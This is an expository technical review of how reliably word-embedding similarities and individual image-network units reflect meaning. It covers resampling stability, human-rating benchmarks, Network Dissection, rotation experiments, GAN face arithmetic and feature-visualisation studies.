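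Word similarities also vary with the choice of documents. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (2018), Maria Antoniak and David Mimno treated a collection of texts as a sample from a larger body that could have been collected. They drew documents at random from the collection, putting each one back before the next draw, until they had as many as the original collection. Such a sample repeats some documents and leaves out about 37% of them. They trained 50 embeddings per setting and compared the results for selected words. With every method they tried, adding or omitting particular documents could change the similarities substantially, and the effect was largest in small collections.

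Random changes in individual lists affect claims about particular words more than claims about general tendencies. Gonen and Goldberg's correlations combine thousands of words, so these changes should mostly average out. A historian who notices that one word has moved next to another in a single decade's newspapers has no such averaging to rely on. Antoniak and Mimno advise against relying on a single embedding for distances and recommend averaging over many resampled collections. The spread between samples also gives a margin of error.

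### Human ratings as an answer key

A word's nearest neighbours may be stable but still reflect its meaning poorly. To check them, researchers usually compare the cosines between word vectors with human ratings of similarity. WordSim-353, one of the best-known test sets, contains 353 rated word pairs, and an embedding's score is the correlation between the ranking of pairs by cosine and the ranking by human rating. Manaal Faruqui, Yulia Tsvetkov and colleagues listed the weaknesses of this practice in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016).

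The most basic weakness is that the ratings mix different kinds of similarity. In WordSim-353, "cup" and "coffee" get a higher rating than "car" and "train", although a car and a train are both vehicles, while a cup and coffee are only used together. An embedding that is excellent at finding words of the same kind would score lower as a result. A single vector also can't adequately represent a word with several senses, and cosines depend partly on word frequency. Many of the sets have no separate portion for tuning, so researchers may tune their settings on the same pairs they use to report results. High scores often fail to predict how well an embedding works in an application.

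Faruqui and colleagues also objected that papers seldom test whether differences in score are significant, and they concluded that the field had to replace this way of evaluating word vectors with better methods. For a correlation of 0.55 over 353 pairs, the margin of error is about ±0.07. Comparing two embeddings on the same pairs is somewhat more precise, but a lead of a point or two may still be due to chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used WordSim-353 to check that debiasing did no damage, and the score went from 54.5 to 54.1. Debiasing had moved the vectors so little that a large change would have been surprising.

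### When a cosine is arbitrary

Harald Steck, Chaitanya Ekanadham and Nathan Kallus raised a more fundamental doubt in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024). They studied simple models that recommend products by taking the dot product of two learned vectors. Multiplying one coordinate by 3 in all the vectors of the first kind, and dividing it by 3 in all those of the second, leaves every dot product unchanged. The model makes exactly the same predictions, but the cosines between vectors of the same kind can change completely:

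| Scaling of the first coordinate | First vector | Second vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| multiplied by 3 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| divided by 3 | (1/3, 1) | (1/3, −1) | −0.8 |

The penalty that discourages large numbers determines whether training fixes this scaling. If the penalty applies to each set of vectors separately, the scaling is fixed. If it applies only to their product, every scaling is equally good. Steck and colleagues showed that one of these scalings makes every item similar only to itself. They suggest training the model on cosines from the start, or comparing items by the model's predictions instead of its internal vectors.

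Word2vec's objective allows the same rescaling, because it uses only dot products between word vectors and neighbour vectors. In practice, though, its cosines seem far from arbitrary. Training starts from small numbers and proceeds in small steps, which tends to keep the two sets of vectors about equally long in every direction. Karkada and colleagues' simplified version has only one vector per word, so the rescaling is impossible, and its cosines matched human similarity rankings about as well as word2vec's. Steck and colleagues' argument is therefore a reason not to trust cosines without knowing how a model was trained, but a much weaker reason to distrust cosines in general.

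### Newer text embeddings

Developers now train many text-embedding models directly on cosines, which removes the freedom to rescale. But Mahajan and colleagues found that several recent models give high cosines even to random pairs of words, so a cosine of 0.7 can indicate a close relation in one model and little or no relation in another.

The choice of embedding affects what researchers measure. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) rates the creativity of language models by the distances between the words they associate. The paper compares these ratings with public leaderboards, using three older word embeddings to compute the distances. On one leaderboard with 30 models, the correlation was 0.53 with GloVe, 0.74 with fastText and 0.76 with MUSE. On another, with 18 models, it was 0.30 with GloVe and 0.80 with MUSE. The paper reports all three sets of results and uses fastText,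 which did not have the highest correlation on either leaderboard, to match another part of its method. Researchers who tried only GloVe might have concluded that the ratings had little relation to the second leaderboard.

Newer models also don't necessarily come closer to human judgement. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) built word vectors from the words people name when shown another word. Their cosines predicted relatedness ratings better than those of fastText or BGE-M3, a multilingual transformer model from 2024. The comparison somewhat favours the association vectors, because they and the ratings both come from people's responses to single words, while BGE-M3 is designed mainly to retrieve passages of text. It still suggests that far more text and a newer design aren't enough to make cosines a faithful measure of relatedness.

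Antoniak and Mimno's remedy is also harder to apply to large text-embedding models. A researcher can train 50 small embeddings on resampled newspapers, but someone who downloads a large model normally gets the result of one training run and can't afford to repeat it. They can instead compare several independently trained models. This can show that a finding is fragile, but not how much of the variation comes from chance, because the models also differ in their data and design.

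## Interpretable units in image networks

In image networks, researchers have found single units that respond to lamps, beds or dogs. Some of these units appear even in networks whose training labels never mentioned the object they respond to.

### Object detectors in a network that learned scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied Places-CNN. It has the same design as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012 with five convolutional layers. It was trained on 2.4 million photographs, each labelled with one of 205 kinds of scene, such as a bedroom or an art gallery. The training data did not identify the objects in the photographs or their locations. The trained network labelled 50.0% of new photographs correctly.

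Zhou and colleagues first checked whether the network relied on objects. They took pictures in which people had outlined the objects and repeatedly deleted the outlined region whose removal lowered the correct scene's score the least, until the network got the scene wrong. The remaining image still included the bed in 87% of bedrooms, but a wall in only 28% and a window in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstores and paintings in 81% of art galleries. The network's answers evidently depend on a few characteristic objects, although this doesn't show that any single unit detects them.

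Zhou and colleagues next examined what each unit responds to. A unit in the last convolutional layer receives input from a square 195 pixels wide, but it may react to only a small part of that square. For each unit, they picked the pictures that activated it most strongly from a set of 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each picture, covered a different spot in each copy with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels, and recorded how much the activation changed. A large change meant that the covered spot mattered. They then centred the resulting maps on the point of strongest activation and averaged them. The area that mattered was about 72 pixels wide on average in the last convolutional layer.

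Knowing these areas, the researchers cut each unit's top 60 pictures down to the regions that activated it. They showed these regions to online workers, who described the common theme in their own words, marked the pictures that didn't fit, and said whether the theme was, for example, a colour, a texture, an object part or an object. To show they were paying attention, workers also had to reject three pictures that barely activated the unit. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their pictures.

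Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, later asked raters whether the workers' descriptions were valid. These are the units whose descriptions passed:

| Layer | Units | Interpretable | Colour or texture | Object | Object units as a share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 2% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 9% |
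| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 109 | 28% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 127 | 33% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 114 | 45% |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, while raters judged nearly half the units in the last layer to be object detectors. The share depends on how the units are counted. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues reported that 115 of the 256 units at the end of the convolutional layers did not detect objects, leaving 141 that did.

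Several units can respond to the same concept. Six units responded to lamps, each to a different type. Nine responded to people, at different sizes or doing different things, and 15 responded to buildings. A network of the same design, trained to name objects that included many animals, had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs.

The scene network tended to develop more detectors for objects that help identify scenes. The number of units per object correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which that object is the most informative clue, but only at 0.54 with how often the object appears in a large set of labelled scenes. Although the labels did not include beds, for example, training rewarded detecting them because beds help distinguish bedrooms from other scenes.

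### Network Dissection, step by step

Having people describe every unit is expensive because large networks have thousands. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the people with a program and a set of labelled pictures.

The picture set, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"), combines several older collections and covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole picture.

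The program runs every picture through the network and collects the activations of one unit, k, at every position of its map. It then finds the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a map has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, so on average fewer than one position per picture exceeds T_k. A unit that responds to something rare may have many positions above the threshold in a few pictures and none in the rest.

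Next, the program enlarges each map to the size of the picture, filling in smoothly between positions, and marks all pixels that reach the threshold. The marked area in picture x is M_k(x). The area that people have labelled with concept c is L_c(x). The program compares the two by their intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where the vertical bars count pixels and both sums run over the pictures. Suppose a unit's marked areas add up to 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 8,000, and 3,000 pixels belong to both. Together the two areas cover 15,000 pixels, so the IoU is 3,000/15,000 = 0.2. The program leaves out pictures that have no labels in the same category as c, because a picture in which nobody labelled any parts can't count against a part detector.

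A unit counts as a detector for a concept if their IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size pass it by sharing about 8% of their pixels. If a unit passes the threshold for several concepts, it counts as a detector only for the one with the highest IoU. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its units detect, so six units that detect lamps add only one to the score. Bau and colleagues say that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

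The fixed share of 0.5% makes the score depend on how much space a concept takes up. If grass covered 10% of all pixels, a unit that marked only grass could score no higher than about 0.05. The method also can't recognise a concept that Broden lacks, so a unit that clearly detects such a concept gets a low score or a wrong label.

### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues tested the automatic labels on an AlexNet trained on scenes. Raters saw 15 pictures for each unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of the patches. They did not know whether a person or the program had supplied the phrase.

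Raters accepted a human-written description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, and these units were counted as interpretable. For these 194 units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions. The comparison somewhat favours the human descriptions, because it includes only units whose human description had already been accepted once.

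The program did worse in earlier layers. In the first layer, raters accepted 37% of its labels and 82% of the human ones. Some of its mistakes were near misses caused by the vocabulary. It labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people wrote "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people wrote "windows". Even in the last layer, raters accepted only 39% of its labels for texture units, compared with 75% for object units.

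These figures are evidence that the automatic labels describe features shared by the pictures that activate a unit most strongly. The raters never saw the pictures that activated a unit moderately, so we can't judge from their answers whether the label fits those too.

### Which networks develop such units

An automatic score let Bau and colleagues compare many networks. Among networks trained with human labels, newer and deeper designs had more unique detectors, with ResNet first and AlexNet last. Training on scenes produced more unique detectors than training on objects, probably because a scene contains many objects worth detecting. Three AlexNets trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors.

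The group also tested networks trained without human labels. One had learned to put the pieces of a picture in order, one to match video frames with sound, and one to add colour to grey photographs. Most of the detectors in these networks were for textures, and few were for objects. The sound network did have units for people and cars, both of which make characteristic noises. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input was always grey.

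A network's accuracy doesn't determine how many interpretable units it has. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but clearly reduced the number of unique detectors.

Zhou and colleagues also took an AlexNet trained on objects, retrained it on scenes, and tracked how its units changed. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units still detected the same concept. Most of the other 117 switched to a concept that shared a visual feature with the old one, such as shape, texture or colour. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls.

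Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a similar gap between supervised and other training in much newer networks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), they tested six vision transformers, a design that has replaced convolutional networks in many applications. Participants studied examples of what activates a feature, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance, the typical score was 86 for a model trained on human labels and between 71 and 80 for four widely used models of about the same size, trained on captions or on pictures alone. The features were directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Colin and colleagues used these instead of single units, reasoning that single units often respond to several unrelated things.

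### Random directions that look meaningful

Testing the claim about units requires comparing them with arbitrary directions in the same layer, and the first well-known comparison was evidence against it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared what activates individual units with what activates random combinations of units.

To study unit i of a layer, researchers usually look at the pictures x with the highest φ(x) · e_i, where φ(x) is the vector of the layer's activations for x, and e_i has a 1 for unit i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a random direction v, first in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The top digits for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and the top digits for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, too, the top photographs for a random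 direction had as much in common as those for a unit. They concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and that the individual units have no special role.

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that Mikolov and colleagues had recently reached a similar but even stronger conclusion about word vectors, because directions in the word space encode a rich set of relations. They added that word vectors are "stable up to a rotation of the space", so single coordinates are unlikely to mean anything.

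This argument holds for word vectors but not for image networks, which set negative values to zero in each unit separately. Suppose two units have the values 3 and −1. Setting negatives to zero gives (3, 0). If the original point is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (2.83, 1.41), which has no negative values to remove, so rotating it back gives (3, −1). Because the result depends on where the axes are, training could make the axes meaningful, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

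### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They multiplied the activations of the layer's 256 units at each position by a random rotation matrix Q, so each of the 256 new coordinates is a mixture of all the old units.

Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to lamps and one that responds to beds. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are 0.71 × lamp + 0.71 × bed and 0.71 × bed − 0.71 × lamp. The first responds to both objects, and the second rises with beds and falls with lamps. Neither is a good detector of either object alone, but the rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers the original values exactly.

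A layer of the real network can also be rotated without changing the network's output. If the original network computes g(f(x)), where f is everything up to the rotated layer and g is everything after it, a second network can compute g(QᵀQf(x)), where Q is the rotation. Since Qᵀ undoes Q, both networks give the same output for every picture.

After the rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations in the same direction reduced the number by less. The choice of axes evidently matters, because if interpretable concepts lay in most directions, different concepts should have replaced the old ones and the number should have stayed about the same.

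The rotated network reverses the rotation before passing values to its later layers, so those layers still receive the original values. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested whether later layers could learn from rotated values directly. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained the last three layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with rotated ones, so a network can apparently classify about as well without interpretable units at this layer. They also repeated the rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of detectors fell sharply in both, though less in the object network, which had fewer to begin with.

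### Why the two studies disagree

Both groups tested random directions in AlexNet, so their results must differ mainly because of how they judged those directions. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the handful of images that activated each direction most strongly and reported that these images seemed to belong together. Bau and colleagues measured how well the areas where each direction was strongly active overlapped with labels across the whole image set.

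The first test is much easier to pass. For example, a direction might combine 0.8 times a bed unit and 0.6 times a dog unit, where each unit reaches 10 in its strongest pictures. The strongest beds score 8 and the strongest dogs only 6, so the top ten pictures may all show beds, and the direction seems to detect only beds. But at a threshold of 4, it also marks every dog that activates the dog unit above 6.7, so the marked area includes many dogs and its IoU with "bed" falls.

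Zhou and colleagues found that, after rotation, the best direction for heads had top pictures that looked highly consistent, but its IoU was lower than that of the best single unit. Szegedy and colleagues had themselves noted that looking at top pictures explains a network's behaviour only on part of its input.

The layer may also help random directions look interpretable. If it places similar pictures close together, the pictures furthest out in any direction will tend to resemble one another. And a person who looks at ten similar pictures can usually find something they share and name it, while the program has to choose from a fixed list.

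The fixed list is a possible weakness in the rotation test, because a rotated direction might have a clear theme that Broden doesn't include and would then count as uninterpretable. But the original units are scored against the same list, so this could explain a drop of 80% only if rotation moved concepts specifically towards things without a label, which seems unlikely. The rotation test is the stronger evidence of the two, although it supports a comparison between the original units and rotated directions, not the claim that each unit has one meaning. Some detectors also remained after the rotation, so random directions aren't meaningless by this measure.

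### Where special axes come from

Individual units are apparently special only because designers usually apply the activation function to each unit separately. A later study, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), replaced this function with ones that act along other axes, and activations then clustered around those axes instead of the units.

If training favours certain axes, separately trained networks might learn similar ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tested this by matching the units of two networks and gradually rotating one of them. The results suggest that the original axes match better than chance, even between networks with different designs or different training images. This is fairly weak agreement, since axes can match better than chance and still differ greatly.

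A recent theory gives conditions under which each unit should represent exactly one concept. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume that every picture results from hidden quantities, such as how much lamp or how much bed it contains. These quantities are never negative, and most are small most of the time. The theory also assumes that the network has as many units as there are hidden quantities and that its activations are never negative. Many solutions then classify equally well. Zhou and Klindt prove that the solution with the smallest average squared activation represents one hidden quantity per unit, provided that the activations have a fixed amount of variation.

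Mixing two quantities in one unit raises the unit's average squared activation. For example, if two independent quantities follow the exponential distribution with mean 1, each has a variance of 1, and a unit that carries one of them has an average squared activation of 2. A unit that carries their sum, divided by √2 to keep the variance at 1, has an average squared activation of 3. Carrying their difference, scaled the same way, would lower the average, but the activation would be negative half the time, which the theory rules out.

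In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, units lined up with hidden quantities when both conditions held. When they allowed negative activations, or drew the hidden quantities from the surface of a sphere, the units stayed mixed, although a weighted sum of units could still recover each quantity. The least plausible requirement for a real network is that it have as many units as hidden quantities. Many researchers think layers represent more concepts than they have units, which would force concepts to share units. Zhou and Klindt call their assumptions idealised and say they rarely hold exactly in real data.

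Units are easier to interpret than random directions, but other directions may be easier still. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found directions by clustering similar activations, then simulated a test in which people predict which pictures activate a feature. In this simulation, the directions were more predictable than single units, including for pictures in the middle of the activation range. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learned 512 directions in a small ResNet and scored them with Network Dissection, using the same cut-off of 0.04. Of these, 407 counted as detectors, covering 269 concepts.

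Removing an interpretable unit from a network tests whether the network uses it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing one barely changes overall accuracy but can badly damage the recognition of particular classes.

### Arithmetic with faces

Offsets also appear in networks that produce pictures. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) trained two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of 100 random numbers into a picture. The other network learns to tell these pictures from real photographs, while the generator learns to make this as hard as possible. Neither network gets any labels.

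In "Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks", Radford, Metz and Chintala had a generator produce 150 images of bedrooms. They drew boxes around 52 windows and trained a linear classifier to predict from the activations in one layer whether a spot belonged to a window. Then they switched off all 200 units to which the classifier gave a positive weight. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and sometimes put a door or a mirror in their place. This shows that the generator used those units to draw windows. But the researchers removed 200 units rather than a single window unit, and they don't report whether removing fewer would have been enough.

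The better-known experiment used a generator trained on about 350,000 faces. The vectors here are the generator's inputs, and each is a list of 100 numbers that stands for the face it produces. Radford and colleagues picked out vectors that produced men with glasses, subtracted vectors for men without glasses, and added vectors for women without glasses. The generator turned the result into an image of a woman with glasses.

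Unlike word-analogy tests, this test doesn't require searching for the nearest existing item or excluding the question words as answers, because the generator can draw a picture for any point. Doing the same arithmetic directly on pixels gave only a noisy overlay of misaligned faces, so the result depends on the learned space. However, the test has no score. Radford and colleagues chose the examples and judged the pictures by eye, and they don't say how often the arithmetic failed.

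The arithmetic gave unstable results with one list for each of the three terms, and worked consistently only when each term was the average of three lists. A likely reason is that every list also determines much else about a face, such as its pose, hair and lighting. Suppose the parts of the lists that determine these other features are independent and equally large. Combining three single lists then makes this part of the result √3 times as large as in an ordinary list. Averaging three lists for each term shrinks this part of each term by a factor of √3, so the total returns to its ordinary size. The result is then more like the inputs on which the generator was trained.

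The same group made a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. Adding it in small steps to random faces turned their heads. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the arithmetic with a later generator and obtained, for example, a smiling man from a smiling woman, a neutral woman and a neutral man. *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* (2019) used far more examples, averaging 2,000 smiling and 2,000 non-smiling faces to compute a smile vector for a network that encodes real photographs.

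Because the arithmetic uses averages, the men with glasses need not be the same men as those without. Similarly, the average offset from countries to capitals doesn't depend on which capital belongs to which country. The face pictures are therefore evidence that a direction for glasses learned from men also works for women, but not that the offset is the same from one man to the next. The failures with single faces suggest that it varies.

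## How well a unit's label fits its behaviour

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues labelled units according to the 60 pictures that activated each one most strongly. A unit with lamps in 50 of those pictures was labelled a lamp detector, even if it failed to respond to nearly all the other lamps in the collection and responded fairly strongly to beds. Looking only at the strongest activations can therefore make a unit seem more reliable and more specialised than it is.

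### One unit under four measures

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, looked at the rest of the pictures too. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes, and recorded how its units responded to the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. One unit, fc6.1199, seems to detect Monarch butterflies, which appear in 1,241 of these photographs. It belongs to a layer after the convolutional ones, so it produces a single number for each picture instead of a map. Its scores are as follows:

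| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the pictures above a threshold that show Monarchs, here for the top 60 | 59/60 = .98 |
| Recall | share of all Monarchs that lie above the same threshold | 59/1,241 = .05 |
| Class selectivity | (mean activation for Monarchs − mean for other pictures) / (sum of the two means) | .92 |
| Maximum informedness | recall + specificity − 1 at the best threshold, where specificity is the share of other pictures below it | .82 |

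The precision is nearly perfect and the recall very poor because the threshold is so high that only 60 pictures pass it. The unit isn't activated at all by 72 Monarchs. A class selectivity of .92 means that the average activation is 24 times as high for Monarchs as for other pictures. This ratio is less decisive than it sounds because about 83% of all pictures don't activate the unit. They pull down the average for other pictures, even though tens of thousands of those activate the unit quite strongly.

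Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies and also lets in more of everything else. An informedness of .82 could come, for example, from a threshold that catches 90% of the Monarchs and 8% of the other pictures. But 8% of the other pictures is about 57,600, compared with 1,117 Monarchs, so about 98% of the pictures above the threshold would show something else. (Gale and colleagues put this share at over 99%, slightly more than their other figures allow.)

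That 98% depends heavily on how rare Monarchs are in the collection. In a set with equal numbers of Monarchs and other pictures, 92% of the pictures above the same threshold would be Monarchs. So whether this unit counts as a good detector depends partly on the set of pictures it is used on.

### What an IoU of 0.04 allows

Network Dissection, the automatic labelling method, avoids part of this bias because it compares the marked regions with the concept across the whole picture set. But it requires only an IoU above 0.04, so two 100-pixel regions pass if they share just 8 pixels (8/192 = 0.042).

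The same IoU can also describe very different units:

| Pixels marked | Pixels of the concept | Pixels shared | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 8 | 0.042 | 8% | 8% |
| 100 | 2,400 | 100 | 0.042 | 100% | 4% |
| 2,400 | 100 | 100 | 0.042 | 4% | 100% |

The units in all three rows would count as detectors. Most of what the first unit marks is outside the concept, and it misses most of the concept. The second marks only areas inside the concept, but covers just a small part of it, as a headlight unit labelled "car" would. The third marks the whole concept but also a lot outside it.

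An IoU of 0.04 is still far above chance. The method marks 0.5% of all pixels for each unit. If those pixels were chosen at random, the expected IoU would be at most 0.005 for any concept. A unit that passes the 0.04 threshold is therefore almost certainly connected with its concept in some way, but calling it a "detector" implies a much stronger connection.

Gale and colleagues checked the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three more recent networks. ImageNet has three classes of bus, and none of the units had buses in at least 75% of the 60 pictures that activated it most strongly, the share that Zhou and colleagues had required in 2014. One unit had no buses in its top 60. These counts may miss some buses, because each ImageNet picture has a single label and a street scene labelled as something else may contain a bus. Still, a high IoU evidently doesn't guarantee high precision,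 even among the pictures that activate a unit most strongly, where one would expect precision to be highest.

### Whether the network has object detectors

Gale and colleagues measured 2,239 units in AlexNet's second fully connected layer. Class selectivity was above .9 for 1,487 of them, but precision was above .9 for only 14. They also used a much stricter measure, the share of a class's pictures ranked above the first picture from outside the class. A perfect detector would score 1. The best unit they found, another one for Monarchs, scored .08. They concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, although they accept that how selective a unit must be to count as one is a question of terminology.

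The strict measure is very sensitive to single pictures, because one odd photograph near the top of the ranking ends the count. The tests also compare units with ImageNet's classes, so a unit that detected wheels perfectly would look like a poor detector of every vehicle class. The earlier claims about object detectors mostly concerned convolutional layers, while the most detailed examples from AlexNet come from the fully connected layers. The results are strong evidence against units that pick out a whole object class without error, but weaker evidence against units that respond to parts or patterns.

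A unit can also be useful without being a good detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe an aeroplane unit in VGG-16, a network trained to recognise scenes. The training labels included runways and hangars but not aeroplanes. The unit's IoU with aeroplanes is only 0.09, yet a simple threshold on it separates aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so the butterfly unit's is (1 + 0.82)/2 = 91%.

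On these figures, the unit Gale and colleagues use to show that the name "detector" is misleading detects its object better than the unit Bau and colleagues present as a genuine detector. The two groups seem to disagree more about how much the object's rarity should count than about how units behave.

A category's rarity matters less when a network combines several units. Gale and colleagues' collection has about 580 other pictures for every Monarch. If a unit passes 90% of Monarchs and 8% of other pictures, about 52 other pictures pass for every Monarch that does. A second unit with the same rates and independent errors would reduce this to 4.6, and a third to 0.4, so most of the remaining pictures would then show Monarchs. The errors of real units are unlikely to be independent, so a network would need more than three units, but it has thousands.

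### Pictures made to excite a unit

Instead of collecting photographs, researchers can generate a picture that strongly activates a unit, a method called feature visualisation. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation, usually with rules that keep the result from looking like noise. The method is meant to isolate what the unit responds to. For example, a synthetic picture might show only a dog's eye, which photographs nearly always show with the rest of the face.

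Gale and colleagues showed people 100 such pictures at a time and asked whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 59.3% of the units in AlexNet's output layer, which were trained to represent particular classes, but for only 4.3% of those in the last convolutional layer. Viewers were told to answer no for shared colours and textures, so the 4.3% excludes units whose pictures clearly shared only those features. The methods could also give conflicting labels for the same unit. Viewers saw dogs in one unit's pictures, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest selectivity was "monitor".

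Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic pictures help people predict what a unit will do. Participants studied reference pictures for a unit in GoogLeNet, an older image network, and chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with the real photographs that activate the unit most. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only one reference, the scores were 65% for synthetic pictures and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that looked especially clear were not significantly easier than random ones, though the groups were small.

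Real photographs had an advantage in this test because the correct answer was one of the photographs that activated the unit most strongly. A participant could match it to the references by general resemblance, without knowing which part of the picture activated the unit.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell how covering part of a picture affects a unit's activation. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the unit, each with a plain square over a different spot. One square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

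Participants chose correctly 68% of the time with synthetic reference images and 60% with none. They scored 66% to 67% with real photographs, with a mixture of both kinds, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the important spot. Synthetic images helped a little, but only about as much as these simpler aids, although their supporters had expected them to have an advantage in this task. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives 63% without any references. The two researchers who designed the test scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants, so lack of effort can't explain the low scores.

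Synthetic visualisations can also mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered GoogLeNet so that the visualisations of its output units showed arbitrary images, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This is a risk for anyone who uses visualisations to audit someone else's network, but only if someone wants to deceive the auditor.

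A second experiment in the same study used an unaltered network. If a synthetic picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats throughout the network. Geirhos and colleagues measured the similarity between activations on a scale where 0 is the similarity for photographs from different classes and 1 is the similarity for photographs from the same class. Synthetic pictures scored near 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

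Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing which pictures a unit responds to most and least is not enough, in general, to predict its response to any other picture. For example, two units could both respond most to the same lamp and least to the same blank wall, yet respond differently to a bed. The proof covers the worst case and doesn't show that real units are this unpredictable. The 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured shows that synthetic pictures provide some information, at least about other extreme pictures. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

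### Weaker pictures and larger models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks. These ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units. With real photographs as references, they answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better on networks with more parameters or more training pictures, and they did worse on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the newest designs, than on GoogLeNet.

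In all these trials, the two photographs were those that activated the unit most and least among the ones available. For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by taking photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, so that about one in a hundred activated the unit more. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. With real references, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to predict with the most extreme photographs were not reliably easy to predict with less extreme ones.

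Some decline is expected because the two photographs differ less in activation. But the activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the strongest photographs form a separate group. This is the most direct evidence that a description based on a unit's top photographs can fit poorly even the photographs ranked just below them.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for units that recur in separately trained vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. They counted two units as shared if each was the unit in its model whose activations correlated most with the other's over a large set of pictures. The number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared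 fraction falls by about 60%. The shared units also became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective.

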